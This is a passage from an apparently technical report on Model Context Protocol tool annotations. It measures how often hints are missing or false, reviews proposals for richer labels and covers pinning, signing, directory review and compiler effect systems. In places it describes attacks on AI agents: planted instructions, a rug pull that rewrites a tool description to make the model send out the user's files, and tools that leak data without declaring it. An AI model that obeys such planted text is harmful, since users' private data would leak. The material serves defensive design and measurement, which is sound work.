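The hints also don't identify which tools can read private data, bring in untrusted content, or send data out. None of them marks private data, so a tool that reads medical records can have the same values as one that reads a public timetable. `openWorldHint: true` applies both to a web search, which brings in untrusted content, and to an email tool, which sends data out. A read-only tool can also disclose data, because a request for a web page can include private text in the URL.

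More detailed labels would help, but they wouldn't capture every risk. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten forbidden combinations of capabilities for agent skills, which are add-ons that extend what an agent can do. Its version of the trifecta includes only private-data access and outward communication. It omits exposure to untrusted content because that depends on how an attack reaches the agent and isn't a fixed capability of a skill.

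The host can track what has happened in the session. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that requires approval for outgoing calls once the agent has read any data, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped all 29 for approval, compared with 18 for a simpler policy based on whether a call reads or writes. It caught the other 11 because it treats web requests as a possible way for data to leave. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the simpler policy. The recordings can't show whether users would have refused the calls, and they all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

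### Proposals for richer declarations

Anyone can propose a change to MCP through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). The three most relevant SEPs would give hosts different kinds of information.

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), by Sam Morrow of GitHub, proposes a check before the call so that the hints can depend on the arguments. The host sends the server a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server returns the tool's definition with hints for that particular call. In the proposal's example, a `manage_files` tool is destructive in general, but the server marks it read-only when the requested action is "read". The tool's ordinary hints still describe the worst case. For the `run_query` tool from the previous section, a host could skip the prompt for a query that only lists titles and still ask before a deletion.

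The first version returned only the annotations. Morrow changed it to return the whole definition after another contributor warned against separate checks for permissions, costs and so on. But the returned definition could include a different input schema, under which the arguments might no longer be valid. The check also gives the server the arguments before the user has approved the call, which could matter if the arguments contain private text and the host doesn't trust the server.

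SEP-1913, which Morrow wrote with Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would attach labels to results. A server could mark returned data as sensitive or private, flag signs of malicious activity and record where the data came from. The labels would stay with the data as the agent worked. After `list_notes` returned private titles, a host could require approval for every call to `share_note` in that session. The server could also label each item separately, so the host could distinguish the user's own notes from saved web pages.

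SEP-1984 proposes a comprehensive set of labels for governance and user experience. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft, saying he couldn't see how the labels would change a client's behavior.

None of the three is part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists them as drafts, meaning each has a sponsor but no approval. The protocol's index from late November 2026 contains only accepted and final proposals, and none of the three is on it. Three smaller proposals, for labels marking secrets, unsafe output and trusted tools, had no sponsor in March.

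The April 2026 charter set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider the proposals together. Morrow and Reichel lead it, and its members include people from Microsoft and Cloudflare. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. It can also build prototypes as extensions, which Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes as disabled by default at every stage. So a supplier who adopted an experimental label couldn't count on ordinary hosts to use it.

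### Hint or contract?

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog offered five questions for judging a proposed label:

1. What would a client do differently because of it?
2. Does the client have to trust the server for the label to be useful?
3. Could it go in `_meta`, a field where suppliers can already put custom data?
4. Does it help a client reason about combinations of tools?
5. Is it a hint or a contract?

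The last question matters most for approval. By the blog's standard, a good hint remains useful even if some servers get it wrong.

The existing `readOnlyHint: true` does badly on this test because its main use is to let a host skip a prompt. It works as a hint only if the host trusts the supplier and can tolerate an occasional mistake. A hypothetical "cannot be undone" label does better, because a false warning takes some of the user's attention and may lead to an unnecessary refusal. The opposite label, "can be undone", would need to be a contract if hosts used it to skip prompts. Whether a label can work as a hint therefore depends on what the host does with it as well as on what the label claims.

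The maintainers have deliberately kept the vocabulary small. Each new label gives suppliers more to fill in and hosts more to interpret. Hefner's objection also applies to any label that changes no decision. A small set also suits developers of autonomous agents, who, according to the blog, see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes.

Enterprise users want more labels than MCP has, and GitHub and OpenAI based SEP-1913 on gaps they found while running MCP in production. Custom data in `_meta` works when one organisation controls both the server and the host, and it lets developers test a label before proposing it. But an off-the-shelf host won't act on a field it doesn't recognise, so labels meant to work everywhere need a shared standard. The charter leaves open whether to use a few well-defined hints or a richer vocabulary.

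The better additions probably use information available only at the time of the call. More fixed labels on `share_note` couldn't identify the recipient or show that the agent has just read a planted instruction. A preflight check through `tools/resolve` could describe the particular call, and labels on results could show what kind of data has entered the session. Both would still depend on what the server declares. A dishonest supplier could give a false preflight answer as easily as set a false hint, and a careless one could leave a result unlabelled.

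## How complete and how accurate declarations are

Researchers counted unlabelled MCP tools three times in 2026, and their results range from 26% to 82% of tools. Much of the difference comes from how they chose servers.

### Which tools carry hints

Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers that had a remote address in the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Of the 98,291 tools returned, 26.0% had none of the four hints and 61.7% had all four.

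These figures make labelling look more common among suppliers than it is, because a single publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of tools have no hints and 30.3% have all four. These percentages are a better guide to what an unfamiliar supplier will do.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) studied servers that run on the user's own machine. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying login details. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints.

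Of the 194 servers in this sample that had any tools, 72 labelled all of them, 122 labelled none, and no server labelled only some. If 1.53% of all servers were partly labelled, the chance of finding none among 194 would be (1 − 0.0153)^194, or about 5%. Partly labelled servers are therefore probably rare in this population, although an earlier, unreleased run found four among 214, and Afsar does not explain the difference.

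When authors label either all of a server's tools or none of them, the share of unlabelled tools is unstable in a sample this small. The largest server had 300 tools, so its author's decision alone accounts for almost 11 percentage points of that share. The share of servers without labels, 62.9%, depends much less on any single author.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports the lowest annotation coverage. Its sample was 100 MCP projects from GitHub, selected by star ranking and manual screening. Of their 1,856 tools, 1,531 (82.5%) lacked annotations.

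| Sample | Tools | No hints |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the official registry | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random npm packages that started | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The result for popular projects is the opposite of what Afsar found. Of 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 16 started, and only 41.5% of the tools on those 16 lacked hints. Several explanations are possible, but nobody has tested them. Projects with many stars tend to be older, and some may predate the hints. The GitHub sample also left out projects that generate their tool definitions when they run, and a generator can label thousands of tools at once. With only 100 servers, a few large unlabelled ones could also have shifted the total.

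The samples don't weight tools by use, so they don't measure how often agents call unlabelled tools. A user who relies on three well-labelled servers may never encounter an unlabelled tool.

### What the existing hints claim

Some of the hints that suppliers set are of little use to a host. In the registry census, 65.8% of tools had a `destructiveHint`, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and only 3.1% were marked as potentially destructive. Without the largest publisher, the last two figures are 11.7% and 3.2%.

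Most declarations make a tool look safer than the defaults would. At least 52.8% of all tools were declared read-only, and another 9.8% were declared to make only additive changes. Together, these shares are about twenty times the share declared possibly destructive, or about eleven times if the largest publisher is left out. Many of these declarations may be true, since many tools only look things up, but a false one can make a host skip a prompt.

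Destructive tools appear to be more common than their labels indicate. Yao and colleagues judged 319 of the 1,519 tools in 40 randomly chosen repositories to be destructive. Their definition is broader than the MCP schema's and includes sending messages and moving money, so some of those tools could truthfully set `destructiveHint: false`. Across their larger sample, they estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a built-in confirmation step, with a wide confidence interval of 43% to 88%.

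A host that applies the defaults will still ask the user before running most of those tools. But if half of all suppliers never label their tools, the host also has to ask before running their harmless searches and listings.

### What counts as a false description

To find false declarations, somebody has to compare them with code. Shi and colleagues did this for tool descriptions. They treat a tool as inconsistent if

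Φclaim ≠ Φact, or Ψact ⊈ Ψclaim.

Φ is the tool's functionality, and Ψ is the set of effects it has on its environment. "Claim" refers to what the description conveys, and "act" refers to what the code does.

The condition on effects allows a description to list effects that never occur, as long as it includes all that do. The condition on functionality is stricter because it also forbids describing features that the code doesn't implement. For example, a tool described as searching local and cloud files is inconsistent if it searches only local ones, even though it does nothing dangerous.

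The effects condition resembles the requirement for truthful hints, that every possible effect of a call must be declared. But omissions have different consequences in the two cases. Shi and colleagues count any effect that a description doesn't mention as undeclared, so a description that omits a deletion is misleading. Under the MCP defaults, a tool with no hints is assumed to have potentially all of the effects they cover, including deletion, so omitting the hints is safe.

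The study divides undeclared side effects into three subtypes. Its examples all involve a tool that claims to search local files by name:

| Subtype | What the description omits | What the code also does | Hint that could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource overconsumption | a cost above some threshold | indexes the whole disk before searching | none |
| State mutation | a lasting change | gives every account on the machine full access to the folder | `readOnlyHint: true` |
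| Data leakage | sensitive data reaching an outside system | uploads the search query to a remote server | `openWorldHint: false` |

A mismatch between a tool's description and its code can also hide side effects. Shi and colleagues give the example of a tool that claims to search for a file by name but deletes it. They class this as misclaimed functionality because the code does a different job from the one described, but a user who lost the file would probably call it an undeclared side effect.

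### How DCIChecker compares text with code

To apply the definition to thousands of tools, Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker. It analyses Python servers without running them:

1. It finds the places where the code registers tools, and extracts each tool's name, schema and description.
2. It starts from the function that handles a call and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of stored secrets.
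3. It gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts. One asks whether they are consistent, and the other asks whether they are inconsistent.
4. If both answers give the same label, including the same subtype, it accepts that label. Otherwise, a third prompt compares the two explanations and decides.

The program prompts the model twice because the wording of the question affects its answer. On 400 manually checked real tools, the prompt about consistency found only 47.21% of the inconsistencies. The prompt about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. In the full procedure, 96.00% of the alarms were correct (precision), and it caught 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (recall). It needed the third prompt for 153 of the tools.

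The recall figure is too optimistic for the whole collection, because of how the researchers chose the 400 tools. They took 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Reviewers found 8 false alarms in the first group and 5 missed inconsistencies in the second, so the program caught 192 of 197. But DCIChecker passes far more tools than it flags. Of 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, it flagged 1,907 and passed 15,123. Applying the same error rates to these totals gives:

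- correct alarms: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- missed inconsistencies: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

Five misses are too few to estimate recall precisely, and a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate implies recall between about 68% and 94%. Correcting for misses also raises the estimated share of inconsistent tools from 11.2% of those with descriptions to about 13%. DCIChecker is still a useful detector, but it is not sound, meaning that code that passes its check may still have tracked effects missing from its declaration.

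DCIChecker did better on mismatches that the researchers created by having a language model alter consistent examples and a person choose the best version of each. It caught 119 of 120 undeclared side effects, but was weakest on vague descriptions, catching 26 of 40. The altered examples may be easier to check than natural ones because each was made to contain a particular inconsistency.

General security scanners miss most of these inconsistencies. Of the 197 real ones, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 and the code scanner Semgrep flagged 5. These scanners look for dangerous code or suspicious instructions, but a tool with neither can still do something its description omits.

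A checker that reads only the server's own code cannot determine some of a tool's effects. Suppose a server on the user's machine has a `delete_note` tool that sends a request to a company's web service, which may or may not keep a backup. A checker could tell that the tool requests a deletion but not whether the deletion is permanent, because the code that controls backups is in the web service.

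### How many tools have undeclared effects

The 1,907 tools flagged as inconsistent belong to 775 of the 2,214 servers (35.0%). Although most tools pass, a user who adds several servers therefore has a good chance of getting at least one inconsistent tool. The 183 servers with at least three inconsistent tools account for 60.3% of the flagged tools.

Undeclared side effects account for 24.8% of the flagged cases, or about 473 tools. That is 2.5% of all 19,200 tools in the collection and 2.8% of those with usable descriptions. Most of the remaining cases are less relevant to approval. In the most common subtype, which makes up 35.4% of flagged cases, the description overstates what the code can do.

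The true share of tools with surprising effects is probably higher than 2.8%. DCIChecker misses some cases, and the totals count each tool only under its main subtype. Two of the real tools in the study show why this matters:

- A tool offers to convert a "local PDF file" using text recognition, but its code uploads the file to an outside service.
- A trading tool promises to ask for explicit approval before it submits an order, but its code submits the order at once.

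Shi and colleagues label both as overclaimed functionality as well as undeclared effects, so the 24.8% may not include them. The trading tool is especially dangerous because an agent relying on it to ask the user has less reason to ask first.

These figures don't measure the accuracy of the four hints, because DCIChecker doesn't check annotations. A tool that deletes a note and says so in its description passes the check even if its author set `readOnlyHint: true`. A weather tool that secretly updates a user profile fails, even if its author correctly set `readOnlyHint: false`. The error rate for hints could differ considerably from the rate for descriptions, since an author may write the description carefully and copy the hints from another tool, or the reverse.

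No published study appears to have directly compared the four hints with code. Trofimov and Novikov recorded only what servers declared, and note that measuring actual behaviour requires analysing the implementation. The nearest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who used a rule-based program to flag destructive tools. In their sample, 5.4% of the destructive tools it flagged were declared read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. Including the destructive tools the program missed raises the share to at least 10.6%. These figures aren't error rates for the hints, because the study uses a broader definition of a destructive tool.

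A direct study seems feasible for open-source servers. Researchers could take every tool marked `readOnlyHint: true`, collect its code as DCIChecker does, and look for operations that write, delete or send. Agreeing on how to classify borderline cases, such as writing access logs or marking messages as read, would be harder.

### Honest mistakes

Some wrong labels probably come from templates. *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, from Zitnik Lab at Harvard, fills in hints at four levels: a general default, then one for the type of tool, one for its category, and finally any setting for the individual tool. It marks database queries as read-only by default. These defaults save a lot of work and are usually right, but a query tool that also saves each search will be mislabeled as read-only unless someone remembers to override the default.

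Other software guesses the labels from the tool's name. The agent framework PraisonAI documents a function that treats names containing "set", "update" or "configure" as idempotent, and names containing "memory", "session", "config" or "local" as closed-world. It would probably label a tool called `update_balance` as safe to repeat, even if the tool adds ten euros on every call. It could label a tool called `session.share` as closed-world, even if the tool emails a transcript. Such labels can be wrong without anyone having lied, and possibly without anyone having checked them.

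The registry census contains signs of this kind of mass production. Each of the four hints can be true, false or absent, which gives 81 possible combinations, but 39.9% of all tools are labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. Most of those tools come from pipeworx-io, and the share falls to 7.3% when that publisher is excluded. The labels may still be correct, because a publisher with thousands of lookup tools would be right to label them all alike, but an error in the template would be repeated across thousands of tools.

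Suppliers outside that fleet vary their labels somewhat. Among servers that offer several tools and use at least one hint, 76.7% have more than one combination of hints, though the most common combination typically covers about four-fifths of a server's tools. The inconsistent descriptions that Shi and colleagues found also cluster. On servers with more than one of them, 66% of the inconsistent tools share their server's most common subtype. The researchers suggest this is due to shared coding habits and templates. One false declaration is a good reason to check the same author's other tools.

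Descriptions can also be incomplete because they were written for programmers rather than models. The Python development kit can take a tool's description from the docstring, a comment that explains what a function does. A programmer maintaining the code may not need the docstring to mention that the function saves a file, since the code shows it, but a model sees only the docstring. If there is no docstring, the tool has no description, which may help explain the 2,170 tools without descriptions.

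A description can also become inaccurate when the code changes and the text doesn't. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days and recorded changes to 19,099 servers' entries. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the servers in a typical cohort had changed something in their entry, but only 3.3% had changed its description. These figures are consistent with suppliers publishing new versions without revisiting the text, but they don't prove it, because many new versions don't need new text. The descriptions Bharti studied were the registry's summaries of each server, which are limited to 100 characters, not the descriptions or hints of individual tools.

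### Deceit, and changes after approval

A mistake can make a tool look safer or more dangerous than it is, while a liar usually has a reason to make it look safer. Reading the code doesn't always show whether a false declaration was a mistake or a lie. In another case from Shi and colleagues, a tool described as repeating a message also returns a secret key from the server's settings, which could be a leftover from testing or a way of stealing the key. The host can block the tool without knowing the motive, but the motive affects what should happen next, because a bug report will lead an honest author to fix the tool but may lead a dishonest one to hide the behaviour better.

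A patient attacker can also start out honest. Suppose a user installs the notes server, sees that `list_notes` is read-only, and tells the host to always allow it. The supplier then has two ways to abuse that approval, both often called a "rug pull":

- **Change the definition.** The supplier might add a new argument to `list_notes`, or rewrite its description to tell the model to pass along the user's other files. The change appears in the tool list the next time the host requests it.
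- **Change the behaviour.** The supplier leaves the definition alone but alters the code so that every call also sends the note titles to an outside address. The host receives the same tool list as before.

An ordinary update can have the same result. The developer might add an analytics service to `list_notes` without thinking about the label. The user's standing approval then covers sharing data with that service, which the tool didn't do when the user approved it.

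Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a company running its own internal servers can base policy on their annotations. The company has good reason to rule out deliberately false annotations, but some may be out of date because someone forgot to update them.

### Pinning and signing

A host can detect a changed tool definition by pinning it. When the user approves a tool, the host computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's name, description, schema and hints. It recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the tool list. If the hashes differ, the host cancels any standing approval and prompts the user to review the new version.

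Bharti recommends a similar method to people who audit the registry: recheck a description as soon as its hash changes, and periodically recheck everything. When auditors can't recheck everything, prioritizing the servers that have changed most in the past works badly. Rechecking the top 5% catches only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions change next, and about 10% when newly added servers are counted too. Past changes do predict future ones, but only 5% of servers have any past description changes to rank them by.

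The host has to compute the hash carefully to avoid false alarms. Bharti's comparison of stored and recomputed hashes produced 34 false alarms among 781 entries, because one program had removed extra spaces before hashing and the other hadn't. A host could also raise false alarms if a server sends its fields in a different order each time. After a few of these, users will learn to dismiss real warnings too.

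Real changes could also cause too many warnings for some users. In Bharti's data, about three-quarters of the servers never changed their registry entry, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. A host that prompted users again after every change would rarely interrupt most people, but it might constantly interrupt those who use a few servers. It could prompt less often by asking only when a hint, the schema or the meaning of the description changes, though somebody would then have to judge whether the meaning had changed.

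Pinning a tool's definition doesn't detect changes in the tool's behaviour. If the server runs on the user's machine, the host can also pin the code by installing one exact version and refusing automatic updates. That keeps out later changes to the package, but it also delays security fixes, and the pinned code may still call a remote service that changes. If the server is remote, the host can pin only the definition, because the supplier controls the running code.

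A digital signature lets the host confirm that a package or definition came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. This protects the user if an attacker breaks into a download site. A supplier can still sign a false label as easily as a correct one, so a signature doesn't make the contents true. It is evidence of who made the claim, which could matter to a directory deciding whether to ban a supplier.

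### What directories require

OpenAI and Anthropic both review tools before listing them in their directories, and both require annotations. OpenAI's rules, set out in *Plugins*, are more detailed and cover a directory shared by ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Developers must set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` correctly and justify each value. They must also verify their identity and, if the server requires a login, supply a demonstration account with sample data. They may not hide side effects, and they must present any action that sends data out as a write action. OpenAI can remove a plugin later if it finds a violation.

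Reviewers appear to question individual labels. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports being told in a rejection notice that one or more annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior" and that every annotation must be set to true or false, not left empty. The developer asked whether this included `idempotentHint`, which OpenAI's reference lists as optional.

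A label that is correct for one directory may be wrong under the protocol. OpenAI tells developers to set `destructiveHint` to true when a tool can cause outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse. Under the MCP schema, the value depends on whether the tool deletes or overwrites data. `share_note` is therefore destructive by OpenAI's definition but additive under the schema. OpenAI's definition is more useful for approval decisions, but the same server may also supply tools to hosts that follow the schema.

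In its policy, Anthropic asks for all applicable annotations, in particular `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `title`. It says missing annotations are the most common problem with submissions and cause 30% of rejections. However, its example of a correct label puts `readOnlyHint` next to the tool's name instead of inside the `annotations` object. This is presumably shorthand, but a developer who copied it exactly would send a hint that other hosts wouldn't find.

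Requiring labels raises coverage, but it can also make tools less safe to use if nobody checks the labels. Before the rule, a developer who didn't understand the hints would leave them out, and a cautious host would assume the tool could do harm. Now the same developer has to choose a value to get listed, and a wrong `readOnlyHint: true` removes the protection of that default. OpenAI's requirement for a written justification should help, because the developer has to think about each label and the reviewer has a specific claim to test.

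A reviewer can catch a tool called `delete_note` that is declared read-only, or run `share_note` and see that it sends an email. The reviewer will probably miss a tool that deletes old notes only on the first day of the month, or a remote server that detects the reviewer's demonstration account and acts as declared for that account. Anthropic (2026) conducts an initial review and ongoing reviews after listing, which may catch later changes, but a supplier can still change the server between reviews.

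| Problem | Pinned definition | Pinned code (local servers) | Signature | Directory review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong from the start | no | no | no | sometimes |
| The supplier changes the label | detects it | prevents it | no | at the next review |
| The supplier changes the code under the same label | no | prevents it | no | sometimes, at the next review |
| An outsider replaces the supplier's package | only if the definition changes | prevents it | detects it | at the next review |

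### The comparison with app privacy labels

Phone apps are an older example of self-declared labels combined with store review. Apple's App Store and Google Play both display developers' statements about the data their apps collect. Shi and colleagues recount that researchers have long compared apps' declared behavior with their actual behavior. Early work compared the permissions an app requested with the functions its code called, and later systems checked for missing privacy disclosures. The recent system InconPreter focuses on leaks that occur only when an app is in a particular state, which a reviewer could easily miss during a short trial.

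Shi and colleagues distinguish between people and models as readers of a declaration. A person installing a torch app may question why it requests access to their contacts, even if the description gives an innocent reason. A model choosing a tool uses the description as its specification, so an error can lead directly to a wrong call.

Phones also have an operating system that enforces permissions. If the user denies a torch app access to contacts, the app can't read the phone's contact list, regardless of its privacy label. Nothing similar stops a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` from making changes unless someone adds such a control.

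## Effect systems, in which a compiler checks the declaration

In a language with an effect system, the compiler works out which effects a function's code can have and compares them with the function's signature. If an author declares a function read-only but its code deletes notes, the program won't compile. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s, at first to find out which parts of a program could safely run at the same time.

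### Recording effects in a type

An ordinary type describes the value a piece of code produces. If `list_notes()` returns a list, the compiler can reject a program that tries to divide the result by seven. An effect system adds a description of what the code may do while it runs. Lucassen (1987) proposed in *Types and Effects*, an MIT doctoral thesis, that every expression in a program should have both a type and an effect.

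The standard notation is a judgement:

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε

In words, the expression e has type τ and effect ε under the assumptions Γ. Γ lists the types of the names that e uses, such as the tools it calls. τ is the type of the result, and ε is the set of effects that evaluating e may have. For the notes server, the effects worth tracking might be `read`, `add`, `delete` and `send`. Programmers call code pure if its effect is the empty set, ∅.

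Functions need an extra step, because defining a function has no effect until somebody calls it. The compiler therefore stores the effect of the function's body inside the function's type. Lucassen calls this the latent effect, and it can be written on the arrow:

delete_note : NoteId –[delete]→ Unit

`delete_note` takes a note's identifier, may delete notes when called, and returns Unit, the return type for functions with no useful result. A program can store `delete_note` in a variable or pass it to another function without deleting anything.

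A call releases the latent effect. The rule for calls, known as the application rule, is:

An effect system gives the function call f(a) the combined effects of evaluating f (ε₁), evaluating the argument a (ε₂), and running the function's body (ε, which is listed in the function's type). Formally, under typing assumptions Γ, if Γ ⊢ f : (τ₁ –[ε]→ τ₂) ! ε₁ and Γ ⊢ a : τ₁ ! ε₂, then Γ ⊢ f(a) : τ₂ ! (ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε).

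A function call's effects are the union of the effects of working out which function to call (ε₁), working out its argument (ε₂) and running its body (ε). ε₁ is usually empty, but it contains `read` if the program first looks up the function's name in a stored note.

### Rejecting a false read-only signature

Suppose an author writes a function that deletes the first note in the collection, but declares that it only reads:

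```
clean_up : Unit –[read]→ Unit
clean_up() =
    let notes = list_notes()
    delete_note(first_id(notes))
```

The compiler starts from three assumptions in Γ:

- list_notes : Unit –[read]→ NoteList
- first_id : NoteList –[∅]→ NoteId
- delete_note : NoteId –[delete]→ Unit

It then applies the rule to each call:

| Call | Function (ε₁) | Argument (ε₂) | Body (ε) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes()` | ∅ | ∅ | {read} | {read} |
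| `first_id(notes)` | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| `delete_note(first_id(notes))` | ∅ | ∅ | {delete} | {delete} |

The function runs the first line and then the second, so its body has the effect {read} ∪ {delete} = {read, delete}. The compiler accepts a signature only if the declared effects include all the computed ones. Here the signature declares only {read}, so the compiler rejects the program and can report that `delete` is missing. The programmer has to add `delete` to the signature or remove the deletion.

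The compiler would accept the declaration {read, delete, send}, even though `clean_up` sends nothing. *Monadic type-and-effect soundness* (2025) states the general principle that a function with fewer effects can be used where the program allows more.

Effects also pass up to callers. Any function that calls `clean_up`, directly or through other functions, has `read` and `delete` in its own effect. DCIChecker, the detector described in the previous section, follows calls only three levels deep. Earlier compilers traced which procedure called which, but Lucassen found that none of the standard methods worked once programs could store procedures in variables and pass them around. When each procedure's type includes its latent effect, the compiler doesn't need to trace calls. It only has to verify declarations, which is easier than estimating effects from scratch.

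### What soundness guarantees

An effect system is sound if every tracked effect of code that passes the check appears in the code's declared type. In Lucassen's version of soundness, a running program allocates, reads and writes only memory locations that its declared effect covers.

The argument follows the program one step at a time. Before `clean_up` runs, its effect is {read, delete}. After the list is returned, the remaining effect is {delete}, and after the deletion the set is empty. Each step's actual effect is within the set at the start of that step, and the set never grows, so the whole run stays within the original set.

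A truthful hint has to satisfy E(a) ⊆ D for every permitted argument a, and the compiler can establish this for the host without trying the arguments one by one. The compiler would include `delete` even for the tool that deletes old notes only on the first day of the month, because the call is in the code.

The guarantee covers only the effects that the system tracks. *Monadic type-and-effect soundness* describes two functions that have very similar effects, although calls to one never finish and calls to the other always do. Likewise, a system that tracks deletion but not cost would accept a tool that runs up a large bill.

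### The price in false warnings

The declared set can be too large, because the compiler has to include effects that may never occur. Lucassen's rule for an `if` expression combines the effects of both branches, although only one runs, and he calls the rule "rather conservative". No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether a given line will ever run, so a sound checker sometimes has to report effects that never occur.

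If `clean_up` gains a `preview` argument and deletes the note only when `preview` is false, its type still includes `delete`, so a host that relied on the type would ask for approval even for a preview. `run_query` had the same problem with its hints. Lucassen decided not to let effects depend on values known only at run time. The remedy is again to split the function in two, but here the compiler ensures that the preview function can't delete anything.

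Temporary work can also cause false warnings. A function that copies a list and sorts the copy in place writes to memory, but its caller can't see those writes. Lucassen lets the programmer put the copy in a private region, a set of memory locations that nothing outside the function can use. The compiler checks that the region is private, then leaves writes to it out of the function's effect. This is similar to testing a borderline read-only tool by whether the user could notice a change, but here the compiler can prove the answer.

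### Effect polymorphism

Functions that take other functions as arguments would cause many more false warnings if each had one fixed set of effects. The standard example is `map`, which applies a function to every item in a list. `map(title_of, notes)` collects titles and changes nothing, while `map(delete_note, ids)` deletes every note on the list. If `map` had to declare one set of effects for both uses, that set would include `delete`, so collecting titles would look like a deletion.

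An effect-polymorphic type uses a variable for the effect:

map : for every effect ε, (a –[ε]→ b, List a) –[ε]→ List b

`map` then has the same effect, ε, as the function passed to it. With `title_of`, ε is ∅ and the call is pure, while with `delete_note`, ε is {delete}. Lucassen's thesis also uses `map` as an example, under its Lisp name, `mapcar`.

Languages differ in how much of this a programmer has to write. *A Mechanized Theory of the Box Calculus* (2023) gives the signature in Koka, a language built around effect types:

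`fun map(xs: list<a>, f: a -> e b): e list<b>`

The `e` before each result is the effect variable. Frank, the language described in *Do be do be do* (2016), leaves this variable implicit, so the signature looks like that of an ordinary `map`. In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller argue that verbosity is the main obstacle to everyday use of effect systems, especially in functions like `map`.

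An agent loop resembles `map` because its effects depend on the functions passed to it. If the model may call any tool it has been given, the loop's effects include those of every tool and of the model call itself. A session with `list_notes` and `share_note` has the type of a program that may read notes and send them, even if the model never combines the two. The type is useful for identifying tools that are dangerous together, but a harmless session with the same tools has the same type.

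### From parallel programs to Koka

Early work on effect systems was more about running code in parallel than about warning anyone. *Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (Gifford and Lucassen, 1986) used a small, fixed set of effect classes. Lucassen's thesis replaced these with polymorphic effects on named regions of memory. A computer can run two pieces of code in parallel if they write to different regions and neither reads what the other writes. *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) presented this approach at a leading programming languages conference.

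Lucassen acknowledged that regions added to the declarations programmers had to write. Talpin and Jouvelot addressed this in *Polymorphic type region and effect inference* by having the compiler reconstruct types and effects. Inference also made it possible to hide effects from programmers entirely. According to *Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* (2026), much of the work that followed used effect information only inside the compiler, and effect types for programmers attracted wider interest only much later.

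Haskell shows effects differently. Its functions are pure by default, and code that acts on the outside world has a type marked `IO`. A Haskell version of `delete_note` would have the type `NoteId -> IO ()`. An ordinary function can't run such an action and return a plain value, so the `IO` mark spreads to callers much as an effect does. Haskell chains these actions with a structure called a monad. The mark is coarse, since reading the clock and erasing a disk are both `IO`. John Launchbury and Simon Peyton Jones found a way for a pure program to contain regions of code that change private memory. Moggi and Sabry later refined this method in *Monadic encapsulation of effects* (2001).

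Tate and Leijen (2010) designed an effect system for programmers to read. They chose a coarse hierarchy, with levels such as `pure` and `io`, to keep signatures short. Leijen's Koka is more detailed and can, for example, track exceptions separately. The maintainers of MCP faced the same choice between detail and brevity.

Koka and Frank also use algebraic effects and handlers, which separate a request for an operation from the code that carries it out. When a program requests `delete("n-4471")`, the handler around it determines what happens. One handler might delete the note, while another prints "would delete n-4471" and continues. Once a handler has dealt with the operation, the effect disappears from the type of the surrounding code, though any effects of the handler itself still appear there.

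### Java's checked exceptions

Rytz and colleagues identify Java's checked exceptions as one effect system that reached a widely used industrial language. An exception is an error that interrupts normal execution. If a Java method may throw a checked exception, such as the `IOException` for a failed file operation, the compiler requires the method either to catch it or to list it after the word `throws`. If the method lists it, the compiler applies the same rule to every caller.

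Java gives programmers several ways around this:

- **Declare everything.** A method can say `throws Exception`, which covers every checked exception. The declaration is true but tells the caller almost nothing.
- **Catch the exception and do nothing.** The compiler counts the exception as handled, although the operation failed and no other code will find out.
- **Wrap it.** The method can catch an `IOException` and throw a `RuntimeException` containing it. Java doesn't check runtime exceptions, so the `throws` clause can stay empty.

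Java's own library uses the third method. Its `map` operation for streams accepts only functions that declare no checked exceptions, because the interface has no variable for the function's effect. A programmer who wants to read a file for each item has to catch or wrap the error. The library includes the `UncheckedIOException` class for wrapping these errors, and its `Files.lines` method throws one if reading fails partway through. Lombok, a popular Java add-on, has a `@SneakyThrows` annotation that lets a method throw a checked exception without declaring it.

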